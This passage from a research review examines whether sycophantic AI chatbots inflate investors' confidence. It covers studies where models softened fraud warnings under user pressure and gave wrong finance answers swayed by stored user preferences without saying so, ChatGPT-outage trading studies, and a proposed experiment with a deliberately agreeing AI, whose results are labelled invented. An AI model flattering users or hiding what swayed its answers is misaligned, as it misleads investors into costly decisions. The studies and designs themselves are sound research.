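| Low-risk | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Legitimate but riskier | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent or implausible | 0% | 13–14% |

The investor's enthusiasm did not weaken the models' warnings about the six worst investments. On a scale from 0 to 5, warnings in the first reply averaged 4.64 for an enthusiastic investor and 4.57 for a neutral one. Later pressure rarely led the models to endorse an investment, with only nine reversals in 3,350 replies. It did soften some warnings, especially those from GPT-4o mini, whose scores fell by an average of 2.33 points after the investor's second message. In one conversation, that model dropped its warning and gave the investor a checklist for going ahead. Warnings from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger.

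By the odds formula, a model's endorsement here was excellent evidence that an investment was not one of the frauds. A human advisor's endorsement was weaker evidence. Someone who thought an investment equally likely to be low-risk or fraudulent should have been about 85% sure it was low-risk after a human advisor endorsed it. But the models endorsed even the low-risk investments less than half the time, which could keep people who invest too little out of the market.

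Powdthavee points out that real frauds are seldom as clear as those in the experiment. The human advisors were members of the public, not professionals. Ordinary overconfidence also seldom involves fraud. None of the twelve scenarios described someone putting half of their savings into a real, fashionable company, where no arithmetic or regulation shows the plan to be wrong and a chatbot could more easily agree.

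Companies that build financial chatbots can also change how strong the chatbots' warnings are. When Powdthavee added instructions designed to maximise user satisfaction, the warnings were about 0.44 points weaker, but every reply still contained one.

### What the chatbot knows about the investor

An investor's preferences may influence a chatbot more when they appear as background information than when the investor argues for them. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on finance questions that have correct answers, many about figures in company filings. The researchers all work for Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

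In one test, the researchers disputed the models' answers and asked them to try again. In a second, they also proposed a wrong answer. In a third, they gave the models invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four of the models on one set of questions, FinanceBench.

| Model | No pressure | User disputes the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | User's preferences favour a wrong answer |
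|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

The same four models answered 80–83% of the questions correctly when the added information was neutral, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop in the last column. In 52–76% of their wrong answers, the models did not mention that the user's preferences had affected the result. When Zhao and colleagues used another AI model to remove the biased information first, accuracy recovered to 61–71%.

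This is close to a worst case, because the researchers wrote each set of preferences to contradict the correct answer. An investor's real history would be irrelevant to most questions and might improve some answers. No investors took part, so the benchmark measures the models' accuracy, not users' confidence. Still, the drop is consistent with what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with user profiles. A chatbot that doesn't go along with a new user's enthusiasm for a fraud may be less reliable for a regular user whose preferences it has stored.

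### Mistakes that investors and chatbots share

A chatbot can also support a poor plan without adapting to the user, if it has learned habits common among investors. For *Biased echoes* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. The prompts described an investor aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high tolerance for risk. The researchers sent each version to each model ten times, for a total of 270 prompts, and compared the recommended portfolios with a low-cost global share fund.

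The recommendations increased all five measured risks. The portfolios invested too heavily in American companies and particular sectors, followed recent trends, relied more on active management and had higher fees. Changing the prompts to counteract these biases helped only partly.

Fees reduce returns without making them less certain, so they are not a risk in the sense of a wider spread of outcomes. The benchmark fund is invested entirely in stocks, so a portfolio that included savings and bonds could do worse on all five measures and still be less likely to lose a large part of its value.

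The investors in these prompts stated no opinion about any company, so the biases are not evidence of sycophancy. But the biases could still lead a chatbot to agree with an investor. Someone who is already keen on American technology shares, partly because they are often in the news, may find that a chatbot trained on similar news is biased towards them too.

These models date from about 2023. Choukhmane and colleagues tested newer models, which favoured diversified funds, so the advice may have improved. But the two studies used different prompts and standards, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models.

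### Arguing with a mistaken belief

Ross and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could instead talk people out of mistaken beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that the statements were wrong. The researchers then picked the statement each person agreed with most and asked why they found it convincing.

In the second of three studies, with 721 people, one group talked to GPT-4o instructed to correct the belief, and another got a response from GPT-4o instructed only to discuss it. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and a fourth defined financial terms. Everyone then rated the statement again.

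The chatbot instructed to correct the misconception lowered agreement with it by 49 points more than defining terms did. On average, discussing the belief with a chatbot without that instruction or writing down one's reasons made no detectable difference compared with defining terms. However, more people in these two groups became entrenched, meaning that they moved at least five points further towards the misconception. This included 27.6% of those who used the chatbot without the instruction and about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons, compared with 10.8% of those who defined terms.

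Putting the belief into words therefore seems to account for about half of the increase in entrenchment, and the chatbot for the rest. Entrenchment could still be slight, since even a five-point move on a 200-point scale counted.

Sycophancy is one possible cause. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports that it partly explains why off-the-shelf chatbots are weak at correcting misconceptions, according to So. But GPT-4o may also have been wrong about the facts. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked it to rate the statements itself, its answers varied, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions. The experiment does not show whether the chatbot adopted the user's mistake or made the same mistake independently.

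The benefit of correction is probably smaller than 49 points. The researchers excluded people who sent the corrective chatbot too few relevant messages, but did not apply this rule to the other groups. They kept only 76% of the corrective group, compared with at least 95% of the others. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the effect would fall to about 37 points, which is still large. Only the corrective group had a conversation of several turns, so longer discussion may explain part of the effect.

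In the first study, the correction was still detectable ten days later. In the third, people changed their minds much less when the chatbot pitched its arguments well below their level of financial knowledge, and they considered it less competent. So a chatbot that simplifies everything may fail to correct the investors who think they know most.

Ross and colleagues measured beliefs rather than choices, and someone who stops believing that past winners will keep winning may still buy them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied choices between two virtual index funds. One was strictly better than the other, so picking the worse fund was a mistake whatever a person's attitude to risk. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted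 the worse one. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

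## Trading during ChatGPT outages

Participants in the investment experiments were told when to make a decision, so the experiments can't show whether chatbots lead investors to trade more often in real markets. ChatGPT outages provide some evidence, because the service sometimes fails without warning for an hour or two while the stock market is open. If investors trade less than usual during an outage, access to ChatGPT was probably making them trade more. Economists call this a natural experiment because an accident determines when people lose access.

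### The same minutes on other days

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, which lasted from 16 minutes to an entire trading day. Some stocks and times of day are busier than others, so the study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. New York time and was still down when the market closed. The comparison days were March 13, 14, 16 and 17, because March 15 also had an outage.

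During ChatGPT outages, retail investors (private individuals) traded 5.6% fewer shares and made 6.3% fewer trades. Brokers often execute small investors' orders away from the exchanges at a fraction of a cent better than the public price, so these fractions help identify retail trades in market data, which don't include traders' names.

This difference measures the effect of losing ChatGPT only if the outage days were otherwise ordinary. OpenAI's incident reports helped identify the causes of 11 outages, such as software bugs and a power failure at a data centre. None of these causes had a plausible link to the stock market. Excluding days with company news, or outages that coincided with major economic announcements, left the drop about the same size.

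Still, the 1.6 million observations come from only 21 outages, so a few unusual days could skew the result. One outage fell on the afternoon of December 26, 2024, when many investors were on holiday, and its comparison days were in the week before Christmas. Xiaoxue He also ran a placebo test that treated the day before each outage as if ChatGPT had failed then. On those days, retail volume was 2.4% lower and the number of trades was 3.6% lower. These drops could be due to chance, but they are about half the size of the drops during actual outages, so part of the main result may be unrelated to ChatGPT.

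The drop is also large relative to the number of people who were using AI to invest. eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025) reports that 30% of 1,000 American retail investors used AI tools to pick or change their investments, 75% more than a year earlier, which implies about 17% in 2024. If those people made 17% of retail trades, they would have had to cut their trading by a third to produce a 5.6% drop. A drop this large is possible if AI users trade much more than other investors, but most trades do not require a chatbot at that moment. Some users could also have switched to Claude or Gemini, which would make the effect of losing ChatGPT smaller than that of losing AI altogether.

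Even if trading really does fall during an outage, investors may only be delaying their orders. If they wait for ChatGPT to return and then place the same orders, their total trading that week doesn't change.

### Which trades disappeared

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, had already found that total trading volume fell significantly during outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that they studied eight outages between February and August 2023 and puts the fall at about 10%. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another article from the same university, puts it at about 6%.

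Trading volume did not fall markedly until about half an hour after an outage began. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to study information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for companies owned largely by institutions that trade often. It was also larger among institutional investors than among retail investors.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao think many of the missing trades were well informed. When someone buys shares because they have understood a company's accounts faster than others, the price tends to rise as other investors catch up. During outages, trades moved prices less and returns varied less, which would be expected if some of the best-informed traders had stopped trading. The 2024 working paper of the same title also reports a narrower gap between buying and selling prices. Dealers widen this gap to protect themselves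 from customers who know more than they do, so a narrower gap fits the same explanation.

Xiaoxue He found similar changes and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. During outages, the effect of trades on prices fell by 15%, one measure of the gap between buying and selling prices fell by 4.4%, and volatility fell by about 9%. Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT gives many retail investors the same signals, and they overreact together. During outages, they go back to buying after overnight falls and selling after overnight rises, which makes it easier for others to trade.

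The two explanations could each be right about different people. ChatGPT might help a fund manager understand an earnings report while encouraging thousands of private investors to sell in response to the same headline. But the changes in volatility and trading costs fit both explanations, so we can't use them to determine which is correct.

### Do prices bounce back?

Later price movements are a better test. Suppose a wave of selling pushes a stock from $50 to $49.50. The price should stay down if the sellers recognised bad news early, but return towards $50 over the following days if they overreacted.

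Xiaoxue He therefore tested whether the balance of retail buying and selling in each five-minute interval predicted later returns. The table shows the estimated price change associated with an interval in which every retail trade was a sale.

| Time after the selling | ChatGPT available | During an outage | Placebo (the day before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | −0.009% | +0.004% | −0.009% |
| 1 day | +0.09% | −0.45% | −0.20% |
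| 3 days | +0.20% | −0.29% | −0.18% |
| 5 days | +0.19% | −0.10% | −0.31% |

When ChatGPT was available, the price dipped slightly after heavy selling but was higher after three days, as the overreaction account predicts. The later rise is statistically significant, but it is about 20 times the size of the dip it would be reversing. Some of the fall would have happened during the selling itself, which these estimates leave out. During outages, heavy selling was followed by further falls, as if the sellers had been right.

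The evidence that ChatGPT caused the difference is weak. The difference between the first two columns is not significant at the usual 5% level in any row. The placebo column also resembles the outage column from one day onwards, although ChatGPT was working on the placebo days.

The results for buying, by contrast, suggest that buyers chose better with ChatGPT than without it. Heavy buying was followed by a three-day gain of 0.16% when ChatGPT was available and a loss of 0.39% during outages. This difference is the most statistically significant in the table (t = −2.79). Xiaoxue He nevertheless reports no significant outage effect for buying, and bases the case for overreaction on the selling results.

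The best support for that case comes from sales that earlier orders and price changes could not predict, for which the three-day contrast was clear (t = 2.79). But the analysis covers two directions of trading, seven time horizons and several ways of dividing the sales, so a couple of strong results in opposite directions do not settle the question.

In 2023, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, which interrupted access for longer than the outages did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts then issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov used the ban to study individual trading accounts. According to Xiaoxue He's summary of their results, the ban made portfolios more volatile and their holdings more correlated but did not change their performance.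 Access to ChatGPT therefore seems to have made these investors' portfolios less risky.

AI's effect on markets may also depend on how many people use it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which chatbots bring more information into prices but also cause their users to make the same mistakes. In the model, growing adoption makes markets more efficient at first, but less efficient past a certain point.

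### Does ChatGPT make investors think alike?

Xiaoxue He calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer", partly because three measures of disagreement among retail investors rose during its outages. All three are based on trading volume. The reasoning is that people trade when they disagree about what a stock is worth, so unusually high volume suggests disagreement.

All three measures could rise without anyone changing their mind. Two of them subtract turnover in the whole market from retail turnover in a stock, so they can rise when other investors cut back more than retail investors do. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that other investors did cut back more. The third measure subtracts the volume expected given the size of recent price changes, which were smaller during outages.

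Stock prices moved together less during outages. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in five-minute returns, versus 20.8% on comparison days. But the strongest common pattern in retail investors' orders explained only 1.5% during outages and 2.5% otherwise, and across the whole market there was no clear difference. If ChatGPT were coordinating retail investors on a large scale, the change should be easier to see in their orders.

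Other evidence suggests that some investors follow AI models' conclusions. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which retail trading began to match AI-generated sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out and stopped doing so during outages.

However, different chatbots can reach different conclusions. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, asked six models how news headlines would affect share prices. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted that AMC's shares would do well the next day and two predicted that they would do badly. When models disagreed more about a stock, it tended to be traded more the next day and to have lower returns over the rest of the week. The link between disagreement and lower returns was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages. So ChatGPT might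 make its users more like each other but less like people who use another model.

Sycophancy should work against uniform views among investors, because it supports optimists and pessimists alike. If ChatGPT brings investors' views closer together, the information it gives everyone must have a larger effect than its tendency to agree, as seems to have happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty decisions. The exception is a stock that nearly all users already like, because agreement would push them all in the same direction.

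Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) extend the outage method to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of chatbot use. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they examine how share prices reacted to company news between March 2023 and November 2025 when one service failed and when several failed at once. Simultaneous failures matter because they leave investors with fewer alternatives. The study still measures stock prices rather than individual decisions to buy.

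### What investors ask

Records of real questions give a closer view of individual investors. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries to one of China's largest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. People asked about companies' prospects, operations, finances and competitors. According to HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, users asked the AI to integrate information in 77.6% of the queries, for instance by explaining an event or comparing companies, and asked for a summary in only 3.3%.

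These categories describe the task, not what the user already believed. Someone who asks why a company's profits will grow may be seeking support for a purchase or checking a newspaper's claim. The counts therefore don't show how often investors seek confirmation.

CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* reports that users were more likely to keep using the platform after concise answers and after answers that had correctly predicted which way a stock would move. This suggests that investors pay some attention to accuracy when they get quick feedback from the market. But it also reports that users responded well to direct, opinionated answers, and that 40% asked only one stock-related question, which gave them no chance to learn how readily the AI agrees.

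The sentiment of the AI's answers also matched the same day's returns, especially for answers that users gave positive feedback. Fan Wu, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". An AI that does this could agree with an enthusiastic investor without being sycophantic.

### Access and agreement

The outage studies estimate the effect of access to ChatGPT and do not isolate the effect of its agreement with users. During an outage, investors lose its help with finding facts and reading accounts as well as its approval of their plans. Trading would fall in the same way during an outage of a frank chatbot that saved people time. A sycophantic chatbot might reduce trading among users who were inclined to do nothing, because it would agree with them.

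None of the outage studies has data on conversations, users' confidence or individual accounts. They can't show whether the people who stopped trading were ChatGPT users, or whether the missing trades would have lost money, as the extra trades of the most active brokerage customers did.

It would help to follow the same traders through an outage, as Wu (2026) did in *AIDA* using public records from the Ethereum blockchain. These records show when traders release new trading programs and when those programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new programs fell by about a third, while existing programs kept trading as usual. Traders apparently used AI to write the programs but not to run them, which total trading volume could not have shown.

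To study agreement, researchers would also need to know what each investor was leaning towards and how sure they were, what the chatbot replied, and what the investor then bought or sold. Even these records could be misleading, because chatbots may agree more with good plans than with bad ones. It would help to study a period when a chatbot became more agreeable but stayed available. This happened with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the update began on a Friday and the company started withdrawing it the following Monday.

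## How laboratory and field studies could measure the effect

A full test of the claim would record what people think before they consult an AI, how sure they are, what they stake and whether they turn out to be right. Each experiment described so far leaves something out. Even *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which had real stakes and a no-advice control, couldn't pay people for reporting their confidence honestly, because most of its tasks had no correct answer to score that confidence against.

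One laboratory experiment could measure all of these things together. The following design is a proposal, and any results given for it are invented.

### A proposed laboratory experiment

Participants would read short summaries of two real companies' accounts and judge which company's profits grew more over the next year. The summaries would leave out names and dates so that nobody could look up the answer. Participants would then state the probability that they were right, from 50% to 100%, and bet any part of $2 on their answer at even odds. They would do this for ten pairs of companies, chosen so that people working alone answer correctly about 60% of the time.

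Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. After each first answer, one group would revise immediately, without advice. Another would spend three minutes rereading the accounts, about as long as a chat takes. A third would talk to an independent AI, which reports a judgement that a model made beforehand from the accounts alone. A fourth would talk to an agreeing AI, which supports the participant's answer whatever it is. The two AIs would write replies of the same length and tone. Everyone would then give a second answer, probability and stake.

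| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Pause against no advice | The effect of more time to think |
| Agreeing AI against pause | The effect of a supportive chat, beyond the time it takes |
| Independent AI against pause | The effect of advice that sometimes objects |
| Agreeing AI against independent AI | The effect of an advisor fitting its answer to the user's |

In the last comparison, the groups differ not only in whether the AI judges independently but also in whether anyone is contradicted, which happens only with the independent AI. Researchers would have the independent AI's judgement on every question, so they could also look only at cases where it matched the participant's first answer, since both groups hear agreement in those cases. If users of the agreeing AI gain less confidence from it by the tenth question, they have probably noticed that it always agrees.

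Each person would stay in one group throughout. Conlon and Schwardmann gave everyone a mixture of treatments. That design needs fewer participants, but someone whom one AI has just contradicted may take the next AI's agreement more seriously. Participants would learn the correct answers only at the end, because earlier feedback would reveal that the agreeing AI agrees even with wrong answers.

People who expect advice may put little effort into their first answers. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, dealt with this by making the answers before and after the advice equally likely to count for payment. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, although the AI was right on 76.3% of the photographs.

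Their results also suggest that the choice of questions can affect whether a study detects an effect of agreement. When people were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their stated probability changed by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Agreement had no detectable average effect once people were about 62% sure that the person was over 21, or 69% sure that the person was under 21. When the AI disagreed, the most confident people changed their stated probability by 20 to 29 percentage points.

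Half of the participants knew how often the AI was right for each age group, and they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others. If a participant's errors and the AI's were independent, the odds formula implies that the AI's agreement should have raised the participant's confidence that a person was over 21 from 70% to about 87%. The errors probably weren't independent, since both judgments were based on the same photograph, but participants still seem to have given the AI's agreement little weight. A verdict without reasons may be less persuasive than a chatbot's reasons. An experiment on agreement therefore needs real conversations and questions on which most people start out unsure.

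### Separating right first answers from wrong ones

Researchers should report changes in confidence separately for right and wrong first answers, because an average can hide the most important effect. If agreement makes people five points surer of both right and wrong answers, the increase usually helps them when they are right and harms them when they are wrong.

The split also shows whether agreement stops people from correcting themselves. Suppose 60 of 100 first answers are right. People who pause to think might correct eight of the 40 wrong answers and abandon three of the 60 right ones, finishing with 65 right. People who talk to the agreeing AI might correct one wrong answer and abandon one right one, finishing with 60. The agreeing AI would then leave them with five fewer correct answers than the people who paused, without talking anyone into a new mistake.

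Splitting the results by whether the second answer was right would be misleading, because the treatments change which second answers are wrong. The wrong answers that remain after good advice may be mostly on the hardest questions, so they aren't comparable to the wrong answers of people who had no advice.

Confidence ratings alone can also miss a change of mind. Someone who goes from 70% sure of company A to 70% sure of company B gives the same rating for a different answer. With two options, researchers can instead track the probability the person gives to their first answer, which here falls from 70% to 30%.

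The effect may also depend on how well calibrated people are at the start. *As Confidence Aligns* found that when overconfident people moved towards the AI's level of confidence, their calibration improved if they had been surer than the AI and worsened if they had been less sure. An experiment that recruited only one of these groups could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Telling praise from new arguments

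A chatbot that agrees usually gives reasons, so testing the agreeing AI would not show whether people respond to its approval or its arguments. A second experiment could vary the two separately. For each pair of companies, researchers would write ten true facts, five favouring each company. The chatbot would mention no facts, three facts picked at random, or three that favour the participant's answer. It would also either endorse and praise the answer or say that it had formed no view, making six versions of the chatbot.

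Giving people endorsement without facts would show the effect of endorsement alone. Giving them supporting facts without endorsement would show the effect of selecting facts from one side, which they might not recognise as agreement. If endorsement made people more receptive to facts, it would have a larger effect when it came with supporting facts.

Researchers would need to check that people understood each version as intended. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so researchers should ask participants afterwards whether they thought the AI agreed with them. In live chats, what the AI says also depends on what the user tells it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore rated the AI's first replies to standard opening messages as well as the full conversations. It would also help to screen participants' messages for relevance before passing them to the chatbot,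 as Naveed and Fain did.

The AI should also sound equally sure in every version. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI that stated its confidence. People were more likely to accept a recommendation when the AI expressed high confidence, even if the recommendation was wrong. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by 20%, compared with 2% for badly calibrated ones. If an endorsing chatbot sounded surer than a neutral one, researchers might mistake the effect of its certainty for the effect of its approval.

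### Paying for honest probabilities

People have little reason to think hard about a probability when nothing depends on it. Economists often use the binarized scoring rule, which gives a person who reports probability q a chance of winning a fixed prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and 1 − q² if it is wrong

Someone who is 80% sure and reports 80% wins 96% of the time when right and 36% of the time when wrong, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% or 90% instead would lower the overall chance to 83%. Reporting q when one's true belief is p lowers the chance of winning by (p − q)², so people have the best chance of winning when they report what they believe. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, showed that this holds whatever a person's attitude to risk. A rule that paid varying amounts of money would give cautious people a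 reason to report probabilities closer to 50%.

In practice, the rule can distort the answers it is meant to improve. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn, then asked them to report that chance. When participants could see how each report would affect their winnings, many reported a number closer to 50% than the true one. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported an error rate above 40%. When participants weren't shown the payment details, false reports were much less common and showed no systematic bias. The small penalty is part of the problem, since a ten-point misreport lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point.

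If people report confidence closer to 50% than they feel, this could hide some of the effect of agreement. Suppose an AI raised people's true confidence from 65% to 80%, but everyone shifted their reports a third of the way back to 50%. Researchers would see a rise from 60% to 70%. Overconfident people might even appear well calibrated. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition, men's greater overconfidence appeared only when participants weren't given the payment details.

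In online studies, asking participants how confident they are without paying them for accuracy may work as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which the binarized rule produced larger errors than asking without payment. In the proposed experiment, researchers would tell participants that honest reports give them the best chance of a bonus and explain the formula only afterwards, as Kovach and colleagues did. Adding a small group that receives no payment for confidence reports would show whether the rule affected the results.

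Researchers should pay each person for only one randomly chosen response. Otherwise, someone could bet $2 on an answer and report low confidence in it to offset the loss if the answer is wrong.

### Greater confidence with better calibration

Researchers can split the Brier score to see how well people's confidence matches their accuracy and, separately, how well they tell their good answers from their bad ones. They group the answers by stated confidence. If group k contains a share w_k of the answers, with stated confidence c_k and a proportion a_k correct, and overall accuracy is a, then

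Brier score = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first sum is calibration error, which is zero when stated confidence matches accuracy in every group. The second is discrimination, which is larger when people are right more often on the answers they are more confident in. The last term depends only on accuracy.

A rise in confidence is not enough to establish harm, as these invented results show. Without advice, people are 60% sure of half their answers and get 55% of those right. They are 80% sure of the rest and get 65% right. The agreeing AI and the independent AI both raise the two confidence levels by five percentage points, but only the independent AI raises accuracy, to 60% and 80%.

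| Invented results | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0.2500 |
| Independent AI | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.2025 |
| Agreeing AI | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.0250 | 0.0025 | 0.2625 |

The independent AI halves overconfidence and the agreeing AI increases it by 50%, but an experiment that measured only confidence would show the same effect for both.

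Measuring calibration error requires many answers at each confidence level. If there are only 25 answers at one level and the true accuracy is 60%, chance alone adds about 0.01 to the squared error for that level, almost as much as the whole calibration error of the people without advice. Researchers should therefore pool answers across participants rather than calculate a score from one person's ten answers.

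### Judging the bets

On a 60% chance, the Kelly stake would be 40 cents of the $2. But with sums this small, a participant could reasonably care only about average winnings and stake everything, so the Kelly stake can't be the only standard.

Another standard could come from stakes that participants place, before the main task, on gambles with known chances of winning, such as 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Suppose someone stakes $0.50 on the 60% gamble and $1.50 on the 80% gamble. If they later stake $1.50 on an answer with a 60% chance of being right, they have staked a dollar more than they would if they knew the odds.

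Their stated confidence helps explain why they bet the extra dollar. If they said they were 80% sure, the larger stake fits a mistaken belief. If they said 60%, the chat may have made them more willing to gamble without making them surer. Haghani and Dewey's players bet badly even when they knew the odds, so people's stakes aren't necessarily wise, but comparing them with stated confidence still separates a change in belief from a change in appetite for risk.

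Mistakes also need to cost enough for people to notice. In *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026), 402 Americans forecast the next week's share price changes for 25 large companies. They chose among five ranges for each share and earned $1 for every correct forecast. More confident people made more extreme forecasts, and confidence predicted this better than overconfidence did. But the two extreme ranges had each occurred in 19% of the previous 100 weeks and the middle one in 22%, so if those frequencies held, choosing an extreme range instead of the middle one cost only three cents a forecast on average.

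### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80% power. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. To compare the average change in confidence between two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the difference researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. In Batista and Griffiths' default group, the standard deviation of the change in confidence was 22.7 points. Detecting a five-point difference with that much variation takes about 320 people per group.

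Accuracy needs a larger sample, because each answer is simply right or wrong. To distinguish accuracy of 55% from 60%, the calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05²

This gives about 1,530 people per group if each answers one question. A study with 320 people per group would have only about a 25% chance of detecting that five-point difference. It could easily report that an AI raised confidence but had "no significant effect" on accuracy, even if the AI had changed both by five points.

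Batista and Griffiths had only about 100 people per group. A study would need about 480 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in discovery rates as large as the one they found between their confirming and disconfirming groups (8.4% against 14.1%).

Asking several questions helps. If a person's results on different questions are only weakly related (a correlation of 0.1), ten questions each would reduce the requirement for accuracy from 1,530 people per group to about 290. But other parts of the design push the numbers up:

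- Only about 40% of first answers would be wrong. To detect a five-point difference in confidence among those answers alone, with one question each, researchers would need about 810 people per group.
- An AI that sometimes objects makes people's reactions more varied. In the disconfirming group, the standard deviation was 35.9 points. Comparing such a group with one like the default group takes about 570 people in each.
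- To test whether praise has a five-point larger effect when facts accompany it, researchers need about 650 people in each of the four versions they compare.

*Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms*, a registered trial of risk warnings, planned to recruit 1,000 people per group. A study of that size would be more than large enough to detect a five-point change in confidence, but if each person answered only one question, it could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about six points or more. Recruitment can also fail. *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, a trial involving AI and financial planners, could not find the 1,000 planners it needed and had to widen its search in November 2026.

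### Changing the assistant in a real app

Laboratory experiments can show whether agreement changes small bets, but not whether it changes how people manage their savings. To study savings, researchers would need the help of a company whose customers already use an AI assistant. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, by Yang, Bauer and colleagues, shows that such partnerships are possible. The researchers gave customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from an AI, and from an AI working with people.

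In a brokerage app, an order that a customer has drafted but not sent shows which trade they are leaning towards and how much they intend to stake. The app could ask how likely they think the share is to beat an index fund over the next three months, let them discuss the order with the assistant, and then ask again. It would record the order they finally placed and, three months later, whether the share had beaten the fund.

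Customers who agreed to take part would get the usual assistant, one instructed to judge plans on their merits, or the usual assistant with an added prompt that presents the best argument against each order before it goes through. The trial would estimate how much each change affects participants' confidence, orders and results. It would provide little evidence about customers who refused, who might be the most confident.

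The main threat is that customers whose app objects to a plan might take it to another chatbot, such as ChatGPT, for reassurance. This would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Asking customers how confident they are might also make them more careful, so a random part of each group should not be asked.

Researchers have already linked investors' beliefs to what they do with their money. Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*, surveyed customers of an online bank, gave half information about past share returns, and compared their answers with their account records. Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2024), in *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior*, registered a five-week trial that showed visitors to a stockbroker's website one of three risk warnings at random. They planned to measure whether people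 opened an account and, among those who did, how much they invested.

If a warning discourages nervous people from opening accounts, the remaining customers may invest more on average even though the warning made nobody bolder. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting everyone who saw the warning and recording zero for those who invested nothing. When testing an AI assistant, they should likewise count customers who drafted an order and then dropped it.

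Earlier trials give little basis for predicting the size of the effect. In a trading simulation with thousands of Canadians, the Behavioural Insights Team found that reward points worth at most 7.5 cents increased trading by 39%. Meyer, Urban and Ahlswede, in *Does feedback on personal investment success help?*, sent monthly reports on returns, costs and risk to customers of an online broker, in a study of more than 1,500 people. Customers who received them traded less and spread their money more widely. But *Does a personalized feedback on investment success mitigate investment mistakes* reported more trading and worse diversification in a similar experiment with almost 2,000 customers. Researchers should therefore publish their main measures and analysis before seeing any results.

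Returns are a poor main measure because they depend so much on luck. If customers' yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a one-point difference takes about 6,300 people per group. The number of trades, their costs and the share of savings invested in a single company would show a change much sooner.

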